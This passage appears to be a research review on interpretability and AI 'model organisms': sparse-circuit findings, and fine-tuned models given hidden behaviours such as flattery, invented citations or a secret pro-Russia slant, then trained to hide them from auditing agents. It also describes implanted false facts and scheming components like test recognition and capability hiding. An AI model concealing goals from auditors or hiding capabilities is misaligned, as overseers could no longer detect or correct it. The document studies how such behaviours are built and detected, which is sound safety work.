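To test for readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They gave every node (a neuron, or a single channel of an attention head or the residual stream) an on-off switch, then optimized the switches to reduce the error on the task plus a penalty for each node left on. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activity from the training data, so it can't respond to the prompt. Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense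 model (one with ordinary, mostly non-zero weights) that predicted text about equally well. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

One circuit closes strings. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to end with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps:

1. In an early layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
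2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

This is one of the tidier cases. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand and chose them because they looked simple.

A second circuit, which counts how deeply lists are nested, led to a prediction about dense models. Each opening bracket produces a signal, and an attention head averages this signal over the text so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than one bracket in 10. The sparse model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this error. This is the best evidence in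 the paper that a finding from the sparse model also applies to dense models, because nobody had trained the dense models to resemble the sparse one. The shared error does not prove that dense models count by averaging, since other methods might also fail on long lists.

### Whether the circuits belong to the model

The pruning program can find circuits that the full model does not use. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning found a circuit that did this with over 95% accuracy using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

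In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged" with a pronoun for the first person named. The two people in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must usually have relied on the first name. Many of the pruned circuits almost always failed on same-gender prompts. Some nodes responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one.

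Drori attributes the problem to the pruning program, not to sparse training. Drori's decision to set removed nodes to zero may also have contributed. It produced smaller circuits than replacing them with their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have had around 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The 16-fold difference is therefore between the circuits that pruning can find, and it might change with a stricter method.

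Evidence that does not depend on pruning still favours sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

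The same result shows how different the two kinds of model are, because few single weights in the dense models had a large effect. Making an ordinary network sparse does not reveal a simpler one inside it either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing 70% of the weights of a trained vision transformer made its circuits larger. That network learned its computation before it was pruned, while the models of Gao and colleagues learned theirs under the sparsity constraint, so they may have learned a different computation.

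Sparse and dense models have similar losses on individual tokens. Gao and colleagues found that these losses correlate about as strongly as those of dense models trained from different seeds. But two networks can both have high loss on the same text and still process it differently.

### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Sparse models are unlikely to replace dense models because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to reach similar ability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights also remains difficult. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one.

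They trained the sparse model together with a set of *bridges*, which translate between the two models before every attention and neuron layer. An encoder turns the dense model's activity into sparse activity using a linear map, then keeps only the largest values. A decoder, which is purely linear, translates back. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training rewards three things:

- Each translation should resemble the other model's actual activity at that point.
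- If a computation starts in the dense model and switches to the sparse one, the output should match the dense model's normal output.
- The same should be true of a computation that starts in the sparse model and switches to the dense one.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by editing one channel of the sparse model and applying the translated edit to the dense model. They took the difference in the channel's activity between two prompts, multiplied it by the channel's row in the decoder, and added the result to the dense model's activity at an adjustable strength.

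In the first test, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and the researchers pushed the channel for quotation mark type towards its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second test, the prompt was code that ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. The researchers edited a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon, as "while True" should. This made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. Both tests used the same four-layer dense model and channels that the researchers had picked by hand, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

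### Could joint training create the match?

Joint training could account for much of this success, because it rewards the decoder for producing activity on which the dense model behaves normally. The dense model already existed, so joint training cannot have given it information about quotation marks. But if the sparse model stores the type of mark in one channel, the decoder has to connect that channel to the direction the dense model uses for the same purpose. Otherwise the dense model would close strings incorrectly after a switch from the sparse model. Editing the channel should then change the dense model's answer even if the two models work out the type of mark in different ways.

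How much this matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that the sparse model is a readable substitute for one particular dense model, then training is supposed to make the two agree. The edits are a fair test of this claim, because training rewarded translating whole states and never changes to a single channel. If the claim is that sparse models in general find the circuits that dense models use, the agreement is weak evidence, because sparse training without bridges doesn't push the model to match a dense one. Gao and colleagues say that the bridged model's circuit for closing strings resembles the one in a sparse model trained alone, but this is a qualitative judgement about one task.

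A more demanding test would train the two models separately and freeze both before fitting the bridges. Another useful test would edit the dense model with the plain difference between its own activity on the two prompts. If this edit worked equally well, the sparse model would have provided a label for a direction but no evidence about how the dense model computes it. Drori's published code can train bridges, but the post reports no results from them.

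Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, went in the opposite direction, from sparse to dense. They trained a small language model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer can be active at once, and then trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. This illustrates how superposition can arise when a network has to compress many features, but the researchers supplied those features, and a dense model trained on text might have different ones.

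It may be possible to compare the two kinds of model without linking them. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a dense language model's computation as the features that interpretability researchers extract with a separately trained network, and used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons. Researchers could use the same method to trace how a dense model closes strings, then compare the result with the circuit that Gao and colleagues found.

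## Behaviours trained in by narrow fine-tuning

Many of the model organisms that safety researchers use are ordinary language models, with no unusual mask, bottleneck or frozen matrix, fine-tuned on a dataset devoted to one behaviour. Training on a single subject leaves marks that can make the behaviour unusually easy to find. Developers train released models on much more varied data, so findings about these organisms may not carry over, even though they share an architecture with released models and a sparse transformer does not.

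### Demonstrations and documents

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) applies the two usual training methods to the same set of 14 hidden behaviours. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of them. The behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Every model plays PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company.

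*Transcript distillation* trains the model on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues told a version of Claude to play PRISM-4 with the target behaviour, and recorded 3,000 conversations designed to bring out that behaviour or test its limits. They added 3,000 conversations on general topics so that the model would otherwise behave normally.

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains the model on descriptions of the behaviour. Another language model wrote 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. After training on these documents, Llama shows the behaviour when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4, even before it has seen any example conversations.

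Many of the models confessed when asked about their behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them to keep it secret. One method fine-tuned them on conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. A stricter method, KTO, also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two recipes and two kinds of secrecy training gives 56 models.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it questioned the model, could use the tools, and submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if at least one guess was right. Averaged over the sets of tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, but in 22.2% of runs on demonstration-trained models with KTO.

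The best tool gives the model the beginnings of many texts, without the usual chat formatting, and lets it continue them. It led to the right answer in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, but helped much less on demonstration-trained ones. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own secret will readily write another, but a naturally trained model with a secret loyalty would have no such documents to imitate. The score is therefore a poor guide to how well the tool would work on a naturally trained model.

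The effect of tools that read or alter a model's internal activity also depended on the training recipe. These tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the same document-trained models and made little difference on their demonstration-trained counterparts. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Part of the gap between the recipes may come from the 3,000 general conversations, since the document recipe includes nothing equivalent to them.

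### What narrow data leave out

*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) gives three main reasons why results from narrowly fine-tuned models might not generalise. First, the training loss covers only a small part of what the model does, so strange behaviour elsewhere goes uncorrected. Emergent misalignment may be an example. Second, the subject of the training data can become too salient, so that the model represents it, or even mentions it, when it has no reason to. Third, the trained behaviour may be fragile. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that auditors who fine-tune an organism to expose its deception may erase the deception instead and mistake this for success.

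When Slocum implanted false facts in models, the facts were too salient. The models brought them up in conversations that were barely related, and two colleagues used the logit lens to show that the models represented the facts before anyone asked about them. When Slocum mixed generic text into the training documents, the models still believed the facts, but they appeared to be less salient.

However, narrowness is a matter of degree. A commenter on the post thought that all training except pretraining on web text is narrow, and that released models show the same faults. The reply was that researchers' fine-tuning is narrower still. Cloud and Slocum add that some customers of AI companies fine-tune models on narrow data, so for those models a narrowly fine-tuned organism is realistic. A future scheming model might also have tendencies that are salient and fragile.

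### Reading the training data off unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a way to detect this salience, which they call the Activation Difference Lens. It requires access to both the organism and the original model, but no knowledge of the training data. It works as follows:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and record the residual stream in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
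2. Subtract the original model's activity from the organism's and average over the N passages. This gives one vector for each position j:

 δ_j = (1/N) Σ_n (h_j^{organism} − h_j^{original})

3. Translate the vectors into words, either with the logit lens or with a method called Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt in which every word appears twice, and records which word the model produces as the repetition.
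4. Add a multiple of the vector to the organism's activity while it answers unrelated questions, making the multiple as large as possible without the answers becoming incoherent.

The passages are unrelated to the fine-tuning, and the model has processed at most five tokens of each. If δ_j still indicates the subject of the fine-tuning, the organism must represent that subject almost regardless of its input.

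Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms: 20 had learned false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six had to conceal a word in a guessing game, and one had a preference for cats. Depending on the organism and base model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words from Patchscope were relevant to the training. The vectors of one organism, which had learned false facts about baking, translated into words such as "culinary". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, this organism began a technical text on baking cakes. The organism with a preference for cats had acquired it from training on only sequences of numbers, and its words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

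They then gave the results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the purpose of the organism's training. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. Roughly, a 2 means the agent identified the broad objective, and a 4 means it also found specific details.

| Information from the lens | Prompts the agent could send | Broad objective identified | Specific details identified |
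|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the lens and five prompts, the agent was more than twice as likely to identify the broad objective as it was with 50 prompts and no lens. It was about 30 times as likely to find details, though this ratio is not very stable because the rate without the lens was only 1%. With the lens and no prompts, the agent identified the objective of 82% of the organisms.

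The method's success is a reason to doubt these organisms as test cases. When Minder and colleagues applied the lens to ordinary chat training, they found little or no trace. Models adapted to a somewhat broader domain had a fainter trace than the organisms. They also compared ten of the organisms with models from before chat training, so the difference included all the changes from chat training, and the agent still identified the false facts about as well. The documents had evidently left a much stronger trace than chat training, which covers far more subjects. An auditing tool that does well on such organisms may be responding to this trace, like the invented detector described earlier, and might fail on a model that learned the same belief from scattered data.

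### Where the trace comes from

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every document in the training data is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss on all of them and never has a cost. To test this, they removed the push while leaving the rest of the organism's activity alone:

h̃ = P h^{organism → original} + (1 − P) h^{organism}, with P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

The matrix P picks out the part of the activity that lies along δ, and the arrow means that the original model's value replaces the organism's there. They did this in three small models with three sets of false facts each. Loss on the training documents rose much more than when they replaced activity along other directions. In the Qwen and Llama models, loss on ordinary text fell, as expected if the models had overfit. The result for Gemma was unclear because training had changed its activity so much that replacing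 the activity along almost any direction did some harm.

If this explanation is right, mixing in ordinary text should weaken the trace, because a constant push towards baking raises the loss on texts about anything else. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 passages from the web. One passage for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of passages and documents, the agent's average grade never rose above 2.

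Mixing in unrelated data can also weaken the trained behaviour, which makes the result harder to interpret. In Llama 3.2 1B, the lowest amount of mixing reduced the trace to the original model's level, but it also reduced the organism's belief in the false facts. Some of the improvement may have come from weakening the behaviour rather than making it more natural. Belief fell less in the other two models. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the organism keeps its behaviour.

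### Three quirks and seven kinds of training

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dealt with this problem by comparing organisms that show a behaviour about equally often. They trained 61 organisms from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three harmless quirks. One gives false advice about baking cakes, one favours Italian food, and one brings up submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the rates were close. These are the rates for the OLMo organisms in their main comparison, on prompts that should bring out the quirk:

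| Quirk | Original model | Integrated training | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| False baking advice | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9–77.5% |

Six of the seven methods fine-tune a finished model using demonstrations, synthetic documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO), each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

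The seventh method, integrated training, has no separate fine-tuning step. OLMo's developers published their training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could take the model from before its DPO stage and repeat that stage with slightly different data. The original set has 378,301 pairs of answers, and the pairs that carry a quirk make up less than 2.5% of the total. For the Italian food quirk, a language model rewrote the better answer in existing pairs about food, changing about 1.2% of the set. For the baking quirk, it wrote new pairs in which the two answers differ in a single fact. Integrated training imitates the case where a developer's preference data happen to lean in some direction, which is a more plausible origin for a quirk than a dataset devoted entirely to it.

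The methods needed very different amounts of data to reach the same rate. For Italian food, 224 synthetic documents had about the same effect on the finished OLMo model as the whole integrated run.

Szablewski and colleagues then tried to recover the quirks with four interpretability methods:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
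- *Steering* adds the average difference in activity between the organism and the original model, much as in the Activation Difference Lens.
- The *logit lens* translates that difference directly into words.
- The *Jacobian lens* does the same but corrects for the way representations change between layers.

Within each quirk, some organisms were much easier to read than others, even though they showed the quirk about equally often. The ranking of training methods by readability also changed between quirks, and often between interpretability methods and between OLMo and Gemma. Researchers therefore can't apply a fixed correction for a training method, such as assuming that document-trained organisms always make a tool look better than it is by a certain amount.

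Retraining the baking organisms with the data in a different order changed the results very little, so chance in training is an unlikely explanation. The source of the data did matter. When Szablewski and colleagues rebuilt the submarine organisms with newly generated examples, the new organisms were generally harder to read, even though they showed the behaviour at a similar rate.

The most consistent finding is that organisms made with integrated training were the hardest or nearly the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering, for every quirk and both base models. The oracle identified the quirk 10.8% of the time in integrated organisms, compared with an average of 41.1% across all trained organisms. The logit lens did not follow this pattern for the Italian food quirk.

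Distillation produced organisms whose quirks were about as hard to detect, at a much lower cost. Szablewski and colleagues had an organism answer prompts and then trained a different base model on its answers, again matching the rates. The oracle identified 16.3% of quirks in these students, and 6.0% when the teacher had been fine-tuned with DPO. They suggest that the student learns from the teacher's normal way of answering and so avoids the odd style of the original training data.

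An organism that is hard to read is not necessarily realistic, though. There is more reason to think integrated training is realistic, because it resembles a real developer's pipeline, but it covers only one stage of training in models with about a billion weights. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to detect. They had no emergent version of any quirk for comparison, so the study shows that the choice of construction matters but not which construction is closest to the target.

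### Why mixing helped in one study and not the other

Szablewski and colleagues could not confirm that mixing in unrelated data makes organisms harder to read. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. They used equal amounts of quirk data and unrelated data, ten times the proportion that was enough for Minder and colleagues.

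Several differences between the two studies could account for this. Minder and colleagues held the number of documents fixed, so more mixing could also weaken the behaviour, as it did in Llama. Szablewski and colleagues removed that effect by matching the rate of behaviour. They also trained far less. Their unmixed document-trained OLMo organism for the baking quirk was trained on 960 documents, while Minder and colleagues trained theirs on 40,000, which gave much more opportunity to overfit. The results conflict less where the measurements are most alike. In the logit lens comparisons where the difference exceeded the noise, mixed organisms tended to be somewhat harder to read.

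About 36% of the chat dataset that the newer study used for mixing was duplicates, so the added data was less varied than intended, which could also have affected the outcome. Even so, the two studies are compatible if mixing removes a constant push towards one subject but leaves other signs of the quirk, which an activation oracle might still detect. A builder who has mixed in ordinary data should therefore check that the trace has gone rather than assume that the organism is now a hard test.

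### Damage outside the behaviour

Fine-tuning can also damage parts of the model unrelated to the intended behaviour. The team at Arcadia Alignment looked for such damage in three groups of organisms: models from AuditBench, models with emergent misalignment, and models trained to play characters such as a poetic or loving assistant. They measured general knowledge, instruction-following, unnecessary refusals and the ability to predict web text. They also measured preference coherence, a score from 0 to 1 for how coherent a model's choices between outcomes are.

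Most organisms kept their general knowledge, so a builder who checked only that would have seen nothing wrong. But preference coherence fell significantly in almost all of them, and the organisms also got worse at following instructions and predicting web text. No organism came close to its original model on every measure.

The team also read what the models wrote. A version of AuditBench's overly deferential model, trained from Qwen 3 14B, used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100% before fine-tuning. Document-trained Qwen models also reproduced their training data. Of 18,584 texts written without an instruction to play the fictional assistant PRISM-4, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its company. The team examined 300 of these and judged that 41% were unrelated to the prompt, which would be about 6% of all the texts. For example, when asked what had inspired a book's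 author, the flattering model answered that it was PRISM-4's communication patterns. About half of the unrelated texts described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact.

Several readers objected that "fried" was too strong. One of AuditBench's builders explained that they had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, using a new chat format, and that their main results came from the Llama models. The reasoning therefore probably broke because of that choice, not because of narrow data in general. But another commenter had also seen Qwen models lose much of their ability to reason after fine-tuning on answers without reasoning, so the problem may affect other organisms built this way.

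A second critic thought only the loss of preference coherence might be meaningful. The critic argued that predicting web text is a poor measure of a chat model, and that a model trained to be poetic or humorous should be expected to follow exact instructions less well. On this view, the organisms are somewhat worse assistants, and their quirks are more noticeable than they should be for testing auditors. The critic saw little problem for research on emergent misalignment or extreme characters, where the model doesn't need to be a normal assistant.

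This is a reasonable correction, and results from AuditBench support it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested three retrained Llama models on four instruction-following benchmarks and found that they kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance. The retraining followed a scan of the auditing agent's transcripts, which had revealed a different kind of damage. Some KTO models finished their answers and then wrote the user's next message as well, because an average of 11.2% of the training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's should have been. In a targeted test, the worst-affected model did this in 66.3% of responses. The figure fell to 0.6% after Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data and retrained the models, and they then repeated all their experiments. The fault was unrelated to the hidden behaviours, so measuring those behaviours could not have revealed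 it.

The leaked training data are harder to dismiss. Independent researchers commented that they had found similar leaks in many other public organisms. They have the organism write many texts, then rank them by how much more likely each one is under the organism than under a reference model. Texts that reveal the planted behaviour often appear among the top ten or hundred. They reported that an auditor with this tool detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average, more than with any other tool so far. As they point out, a future deceptive model would have no such documents to leak, so the result is stronger evidence about the organisms than about how easily one could catch such a model.

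### Training for several goals at once

A fine-tuned organism may have the right behaviour and still be unrealistic, so its builder needs measures of success beyond that behaviour. *How to train your model organism* compares each organism with its original model on general knowledge, chat quality and two kinds of naturalness.

*Activation naturalness* uses the Activation Difference Lens. A language model counts how many of the words from Patchscope are relevant to the planted behaviour, and a perfectly natural organism would have none. *Reasoning naturalness* measures whether a judge can tell the organism's reasoning from the original model's. Both models solve the same school mathematics problems, and the judge sees a few examples from each before deciding which model wrote a given chain of thought. For a natural organism, the judge should be right only half the time. The paper rescales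 all the measures so that 1 means the organism is indistinguishable from the original model.

Existing organisms have different weaknesses by these standards. The 80 organisms with hidden yes-or-no rules retained only 46.7% of the original model's reasoning naturalness, and retraining them with DPO restored much of it. In Szablewski and colleagues' suite, document-trained organisms with the baking quirk scored about 75% to 78% for activation naturalness.

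To improve on this, the paper treats training as a constrained problem, in which the behaviour should be as strong as possible while every other measure stays above a minimum. In practice, this comes down to training the behaviour first and then moving the weights part of the way back:

W = (1 − q) W_{original} + q W_{trained}

The organism is unchanged at q = 1 and reverts to the original model at q = 0. The hope is that some value in between removes most of the damage but little of the behaviour.

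The researchers tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with three planted biases in medical questions. One organism recommends more aggressive treatment for young patients. At q = 0.8, it gave the biased answer about as often as before, roughly three quarters of the time. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to count as installed. Over the range of q values they tried, medical accuracy relative to the original model rose from 0.82 to 0.97, and reasoning naturalness rose from 0.91 to 1.0. An organism can therefore keep its bias and gain some of this improvement, but not necessarily all of it. For each bias, merged organisms had the best overall scores of any training method.

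Some of this success is built into the method, because the scores measure distance from the original model and merging moves the weights towards it. The design did not guarantee, however, that the bias would persist until q was well below 0.8, as it did. The scores do not show whether the organism resembles a model that absorbed the same bias from ordinary medical text, since such a model might differ from its own starting point in many ways. The paper warns that its measures are only proxies for realism and that builders could optimise them too far.

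The experiments complicate the advice about mixing. Adding chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, by between 0.028 and 0.157, because the organisms copied the style of the added data. With one dataset, 11.1% of their chains of thought contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Mixing was also unnecessary for keeping activations natural, since their naturalness was already at least 0.989 in every organism trained without it. The organisms had learned only which answer to choose, so their training may have contained too little text on any one subject to leave a readable trace. The paper advises adding chat data only for a specific reason. Minder and colleagues tested web passages instead, which may not affect the style of a model's reasoning in the same way.

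The paper also tested whether natural organisms are harder to audit, using 163 organisms with the three biases, and the results were mixed. Among organisms with a racial bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those with higher medical accuracy (rank correlation 0.49). Among organisms with a gender bias, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (correlation −0.40).

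## Criteria for transferring a conclusion

A model organism can look natural on every available measure and still be a poor guide to other models. The cases so far suggest seven tests for whether a finding carries over, ordered roughly from least to most effort. Tests 1, 5, 6 and 7 follow published advice. Tests 2, 3 and 4 are inferred from the cases and have not yet been tried as general rules.

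### 1. Name the claim and the target

Before the experiment, the researcher writes down what kind of claim it should support (possibility, mechanism, rate, method or bound) and which models the claim is about. For trials in which people use AI tools, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends specifying the people, tasks, organisations and AI systems to which the findings apply, and what further evidence would justify extending them to others.

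A claim fails this test if its target is much broader than the evidence, or too vague for any experiment to contradict the claim. "Llama 3 8B cannot combine two facts that it learned by fine-tuning on separate documents" passes, and it still holds. "Language models cannot combine two facts without writing them down" fails because it was too broad for its evidence, and it turned out to be false.

The best organism also depends on the claim. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* (Athéa and Heck, 2026) compares two lines of mice with the mutation behind Huntington's disease, which gradually destroys a part of the brain that controls movement. R6/2 mice fall ill quickly, which suits short experiments but doesn't match the slow decline seen in patients. zQ175 mice show no obvious loss of neurons, but their cells deteriorate over time, which makes them better for studying the course of the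 disease before symptoms appear.

### 2. Set aside what the design guarantees

The researcher removes from the results every outcome that holds for all values of the trainable weights. Outcomes that the design favours or that training on the data rewards can stay, but they are weaker evidence. If no outcomes remain, there is no finding to transfer.

Researchers can easily miss that a design guarantees a result if they rely on reasoning alone, so a control helps. They repeat the measurement on a model that has the constraint but cannot have the property, such as a network with random weights. If the same result appears, it came from the design or from the measure. Deutch and colleagues used such a control and found that a random network resembled fine-tuning about as much as a trained language model did.

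### 3. Look for leaks

This test applies to designs that block information. The first step is to trace on paper every path from the blocked source to the output. The second is to train a small classifier to recover the blocked information from the model's activity after the constraint. A classifier may find information that the model never uses, so the third and most informative step is to change the blocked information while keeping the permitted channel the same, and check whether the output changes.

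If changing information outside the permitted channel changes the model's output while the channel's contents stay fixed, that counts against any claim that the output depends on the channel alone. If the output stays the same, that supports the claim, but only for the kinds of information the researcher tried. A leak doesn't necessarily make a model less like an ordinary one. Leaky concept bottlenecks performed more like ordinary networks than strict ones did, but they were poor examples of the property their builders wanted to study.

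### 4. Weaken the constraint in steps

A constraint sweep should go down to zero if possible. A finding that persists at zero does not depend on the constraint, while one that fades as the constraint weakens probably does, like the advantage that disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing matrix. Extrapolating from a gradual change can mislead. When models were trained on insecure code, full fine-tuning moved the model in the opposite direction from the adapters.

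A sweep tests only the choice it varies. Llama 3 8B failed the two-hop questions with and without frozen layers, which made the failure look robust, but the invented facts stayed in separate documents throughout. If two choices interact, as the frozen embedding and the residual connection did, the researcher has to vary them together.

For behaviours trained in through data, the researcher can vary the strength of the behaviour instead. *How to train your model organism* points out that a low-rank adapter can be merged with the original model by multiplying the adapter's constant α by a factor q, so varying the strength this way needs no further training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest training each quirk at several rates. In their suite, the quirks that appeared more often were easier to detect, but they differed in other ways too, so the rate may not be the reason.

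### 5. Build the property in independent ways

As Ward advises in *Three types of model organism*, the researcher builds the same kind of model through several independent training pipelines and looks for agreement. How much the agreement is worth depends on how independent the pipelines are. Suppose each of three organisms has a 30% chance of showing a result only because of the way researchers built it. If these chances are independent, all three will mislead together with probability

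0.3³ = 0.027

Now suppose that the three may share a flaw, such as training data in the same style. The flaw occurs with probability 0.2 and misleads in all three organisms. Without it, each organism misleads with probability 0.125, so the risk for any one of them is still 30%. The probability that all three mislead is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.20

The three sets of bad advice that made models misaligned in similar ways were probably closer to this second case, since insecure code produced a quite different direction.

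Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers keep a variety of quirks but also test each interpretability method on organisms produced by many training methods and matched for how often they show the behaviour. Results that differ between organisms count against transfer and can reveal which choice matters. Even consistent results are never conclusive, because every organism was still deliberately given the property.

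### 6. Check that the model is otherwise normal

The researcher compares the organism with its original model on abilities and habits that the construction should have left alone. This is less common than one might expect. *How to train your model organism* reviews eleven earlier studies, all of which reported how often the target behaviour occurred. Only four explicitly reported tests of general knowledge, one the naturalness of the reasoning and one the naturalness of the activations. None fully reported general chat quality. (The review is a little harsh on AuditBench, whose builders did test instruction-following in some of their models.)

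The behaviour should also be absent on prompts that aren't meant to elicit it. *How to train your model organism* recommends measuring it on matched prompts without the trigger, because an organism may have learned to give the target answer to everything. A quirk that is visible in ordinary conversation is also a poor test of an interpretability tool. Szablewski and colleagues gave a language model their organisms' ordinary answers without telling it the quirks. It could often identify the submarine quirk from the answers of the document-trained OLMo organisms, so they left those organisms out of their main results.

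Damage matters most for claims about methods, since it can make a method look better or worse than it is. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can match its original on every benchmark and still implement the behaviour in an unusual way. The test hardly applies to a network with 50 neurons, which has no normal version for comparison.

### 7. Make a prediction about a naturally trained model

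The researcher uses the constructed model to predict something about an unconstrained model, preferably something that rival explanations do not predict, and then tests the prediction. For example, the sparse transformer's bracket-counting circuit led researchers to predict that dense models would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and they did. A correct prediction is stronger evidence the less likely the result was on other grounds. A failed prediction is evidence against the claim that the target model uses the mechanism, but not against the claim that the mechanism is possible.

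Predictions about interventions are especially useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an organism that stands in for a particular target has to respond to manipulation as the target would. Athéa and Heck likewise treat comparable effects of the same manipulation in the model and the target as a separate kind of similarity. Testing such a prediction also eases the extrapolator's circle a little, because it requires knowing only one consequence of the mechanism in the target rather than the whole mechanism.

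For example, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* tests lessons from toy models and model organisms in a larger alignment-training pipeline.

### What animal researchers ask

Researchers who use animals to study mental illness have faced this problem for decades. The best-known criteria come from Willner, who proposed them in the 1980s for animal models of depression. Van den Berg (2022), in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, explains them:

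- *Face validity*: the animal's symptoms resemble the patient's, and they are specific to the illness.
- *Predictive validity*: treatments that help patients also work in the animal, and treatments that don't help patients fail in it.
- *Construct validity*: the symptoms have a clear interpretation in both species and arise in corresponding ways.

In one well-known experiment, dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks later accepted shocks passively even when they could escape. Antidepressants reversed this helplessness, but several drugs ineffective against depression did not, which is good evidence of predictive validity. Face validity was less clear, because helplessness also occurs in other psychiatric disorders. Willner's example for construct validity was infant monkeys separated from their mothers. They develop symptoms like those of human infants separated from theirs, presumably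 for the same reason, but researchers do not agree on how that condition relates to adult depression.

Face validity provides little evidence when a property is imposed by construction, because the builder put the resemblance there. Test 2 excludes this resemblance, except in details the builder did not choose. Tests 3, 4 and 5 bear on construct validity because they check whether the property arises in the way the researcher thinks it does. Test 7 is closest to predictive validity, which, as Athéa and Heck observe, nobody can confirm until results from the target are available. Test 7 has the same weakness.

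Some behavioural tests for depression in rodents have no direct human equivalent, and researchers accept them mainly because existing antidepressants change the result. This reasoning is circular, and an AI benchmark would have the same flaw if its builders kept only the model organisms on which current tools succeed.

Willner's list never became a universal standard. *Logical fallacies in animal model research* reports that the criteria still vary from study to study, and *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, by Belzung and Lemoine, proposes nine. Van den Berg traces a shift that may be more useful, from trying to reproduce a whole syndrome in an animal to modelling its component parts. The equivalent for scheming would be to build separate model organisms for parts such as recognising a test and hiding a capability. Current models may already show some of these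 parts, which would make test 7 possible.

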